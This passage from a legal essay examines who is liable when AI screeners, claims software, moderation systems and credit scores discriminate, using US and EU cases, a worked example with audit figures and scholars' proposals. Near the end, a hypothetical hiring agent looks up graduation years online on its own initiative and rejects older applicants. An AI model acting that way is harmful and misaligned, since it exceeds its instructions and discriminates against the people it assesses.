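Insurance may cover part of the loss. Employment practices policies usually cover discrimination claims, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI from other business policies. In 2025 the insurer W.R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for almost any claim connected with AI, for policies covering directors and professional services. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A broad exclusion could leave a vendor whose only product is a screener to pay any indemnity from its own assets. An employer should therefore read the vendor's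 policy as well as its own.

### Insurers and their vendors

Insurers are in much the same position as employers. State regulators hold them responsible for prices and claims decisions made with a vendor's model. In the only large American case so far about biased claims software, homeowners sued only the insurer.

The Black homeowners in *Huskey v. State Farm* blame the extra scrutiny of their claims on the company's fraud-detection software. They had no access to the software, so they relied on a survey of about 800 State Farm customers, in which Black homeowners reported more delay and paperwork, and on research showing that such software can be biased. In September 2023 a federal judge in Chicago allowed one claim under the Fair Housing Act to go ahead and dismissed others. As in *Mobley*, the judge ruled on the complaint, not the evidence. People's memories of how long a claim took are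 weak proof of what a model did, but State Farm's records could confirm or refute the allegation.

A challenge to insurance prices faces a further obstacle because Congress has left most insurance regulation to the states. A federal statute can't override a state insurance law unless the statute specifically concerns insurance. In 2003 one appeals court let customers sue Allstate over credit scores that allegedly raised prices for Black and Hispanic people. In 2008 another appeals court dismissed a similar case against Farmers because it would interfere with Missouri's regulation of prices. Customers in the second court's area would have to rely largely on their state regulator.

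### Why American platforms seldom lose

People whose posts a platform has wrongly removed have the weakest claims. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act usually blocks their lawsuits. In *Sikhs for Justice v. Facebook* (2015), a human rights group alleged that Facebook had blocked its page in India because of its members' religion and national origin. A federal judge dismissed the discrimination claim under Section 230 without deciding whether it was true.

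The First Amendment doesn't help these users, since it restricts the government, not private companies. It protects the platforms, as *Moody v. NetChoice* indicated. In *Newman v. Google*, Black and Hispanic video makers argued in a contract claim that YouTube had promised to apply its rules to everyone equally. In 2023 the judge accepted that an algorithm could discriminate by race but dismissed the case, because comparing a small number of videos fell far short of showing that YouTube's algorithm did. Better statistics might have helped with that problem, but outsiders can rarely get them.

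Platforms have less legal protection when they help advertisers choose an audience. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a woman alleged that Facebook withheld insurance advertisements from her because of her age and sex. A California appeals court let her case proceed because Facebook had designed the tools that sorted people by those characteristics. A biased advertising system is therefore a greater legal risk in the United States than a biased moderation system.

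The EU relies more on regulators. The European Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Digital Services Act. Its first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading blue ticks, a poor advertising archive and keeping data from researchers, not for biased moderation. The Act also lets users challenge a removal and claim damages. In 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled for Danny Mekić, an X user, without requiring him to show discrimination, because X had made his account harder to find and hadn't properly explained why.

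### Europe's rules for companies that supply scores

In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice dealt with a problem much like Workday's. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a low score, and a bank refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave her only general information and said that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

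Under Article 22 of the GDPR, companies may not make decisions with serious effects on people entirely by machine unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The EU Court of Justice held that when SCHUFA, a credit agency, produces a score, that is itself such a decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and SCHUFA wouldn't have to. This is close to Judge Lin's reasoning about Workday, although neither court relied on the other. A hiring vendor whose scores largely determine who gets an interview could have the same duties as SCHUFA.

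In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court added that people are entitled to a clear explanation of how a company used their data to reach the result. If the company says this would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. The GDPR also allows compensation for a breach. But these are data-protection rights, and breaching them doesn't prove indirect discrimination.

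In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make claims for harm caused by AI easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, required courts to presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants now depend on each country's ordinary liability rules and on the equality directives, which already shift the burden of proof to the defendant once there is good evidence of discrimination.

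The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault, for products sold from 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but a lost job or a higher insurance premium is not enough for a claim. Its preamble says that discrimination does not by itself create liability. Someone whose rejection led to a diagnosed psychological illness might try to claim under the directive, but would have to show that the software was defective and had caused the illness.

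### A worked case with three companies

Suppose a developer makes a general language model. A California vendor uses it to build an AI agent that reads applications and rejects people, and a California employer configures the agent to prefer candidates with no more than seven years' experience. The agent advances 300 of 1,000 applicants under 40 and 150 of 1,000 applicants aged 40 or over. The impact ratio is 0.50, and a gap this large is almost certainly not due to chance.

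The first job is to find out which company's contribution produced the gap. If the employer has kept the agent's logs, a tester can rerun the same applications with one part changed at a time:

| Version of the agent | Under 40 advanced | 40 or over advanced |
|---|---|---|
| As used | 30% | 15% |
| Without the employer's experience limit | 30% | 26% |
| Also without the vendor's ranking instructions | 30% | 29% |

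The experience limit accounts for 11 of the 15 percentage points and the vendor's instructions for three. The remaining percentage point could easily be chance. Because the limit and the instructions may affect each other, the tester should also remove them in the opposite order before trusting these shares.

An older applicant has the strongest case against the employer, which is liable for the whole practice, not just its own 11 points. Under the federal age law, the employer can defend itself by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. This is easier than proving business necessity, and the applicant can't win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. The employer would need evidence that people with long experience do the job worse or leave sooner. California's law is stricter and would require the employer to prove business necessity.

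The vendor is the next likely defendant, on the theory in *Mobley*, and the case against it depends largely on what the employer delegated. The vendor looks like a legal agent if its AI agent sent rejections by itself, but more like the spreadsheet if the AI agent only applied the seven-year limit as instructed. The three-point gap is the best evidence that the vendor's own design contributed, particularly if the same gap appears at its other customers.

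The model's developer would be hard to sue. No employer asked the developer to choose anybody, and tests of the model alone found no clear gap. California also forbids helping someone else to discriminate, but an applicant would have to show that the developer knew about the discrimination and gave substantial help. An email in which the vendor reported the problem and asked the developer to keep quiet would be much stronger evidence than the model's general reputation for bias.

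| Defendant | Main theory | Evidence that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Disparate impact by age | Selection rates, and proof that the experience limit is justified |
| Vendor | Liability as the employer's legal agent | Who could reject applicants, and the gap that remains without the employer's settings |
| Model developer | Knowingly helping discrimination | Tests of the model alone, and messages showing what the developer knew |

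Liability also depends on where the case is brought. In Illinois or Florida, federal courts would dismiss the disparate-impact claim under the federal age law because the people rejected were applicants, not employees. In Germany, the case would start with a claim of indirect discrimination against the employer. Under *SCHUFA*, the applicant could also ask the vendor to explain the score if the employer had relied heavily on it.

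Now suppose the logs show that the agent, without being told to consider age, looked up applicants' graduation years online and rejected everyone who had graduated before 2000. A manager who did that would be committing disparate treatment, but courts have mostly required intent, and here no person intended it. The applicants can still claim disparate impact, but in the United States that usually means a smaller award and, for age, an easier defence.

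### What scholars propose

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024) that because software has no state of mind, the law should judge AI by objective standards and hold the people and companies that use it responsible. Their main examples are defamation and copyright. Their approach would treat the employer in the graduation-year case as if a manager had made the search. That seems right when the agent explicitly uses age. It is harder to apply when a model combines hundreds of inputs, one of which happens to correlate with age, because disparate impact already covers that case and allows defences that disparate treatment lacks.

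In *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* (2020), Ifeoma Ajunwa proposes that if an employer failed to audit its hiring software and correct any disparate impact, a court could treat that failure as initial evidence of intent to discriminate. She would also give vendors a duty of care towards applicants, and give applicants a right to see the information used about them, similar to what Kistler and Bhaumik are asking for. The audit rule would give employers a strong reason to test. But it conflicts with the precedent Lin followed in 2024, under which even knowing about a disparate impact does not prove intent, so Congress or a higher court would probably have to adopt it. The rule would also have to require adequate tests, or employers would buy the cheapest audit available.

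A third idea is to make the AI agent itself liable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most advanced robots the legal status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected that year that people could use this status to avoid liability themselves. The objection is convincing for hiring. Unless the law also required someone to fund or insure the agent, a rejected applicant could win the case and collect nothing, and the employer would have less reason to test its software.
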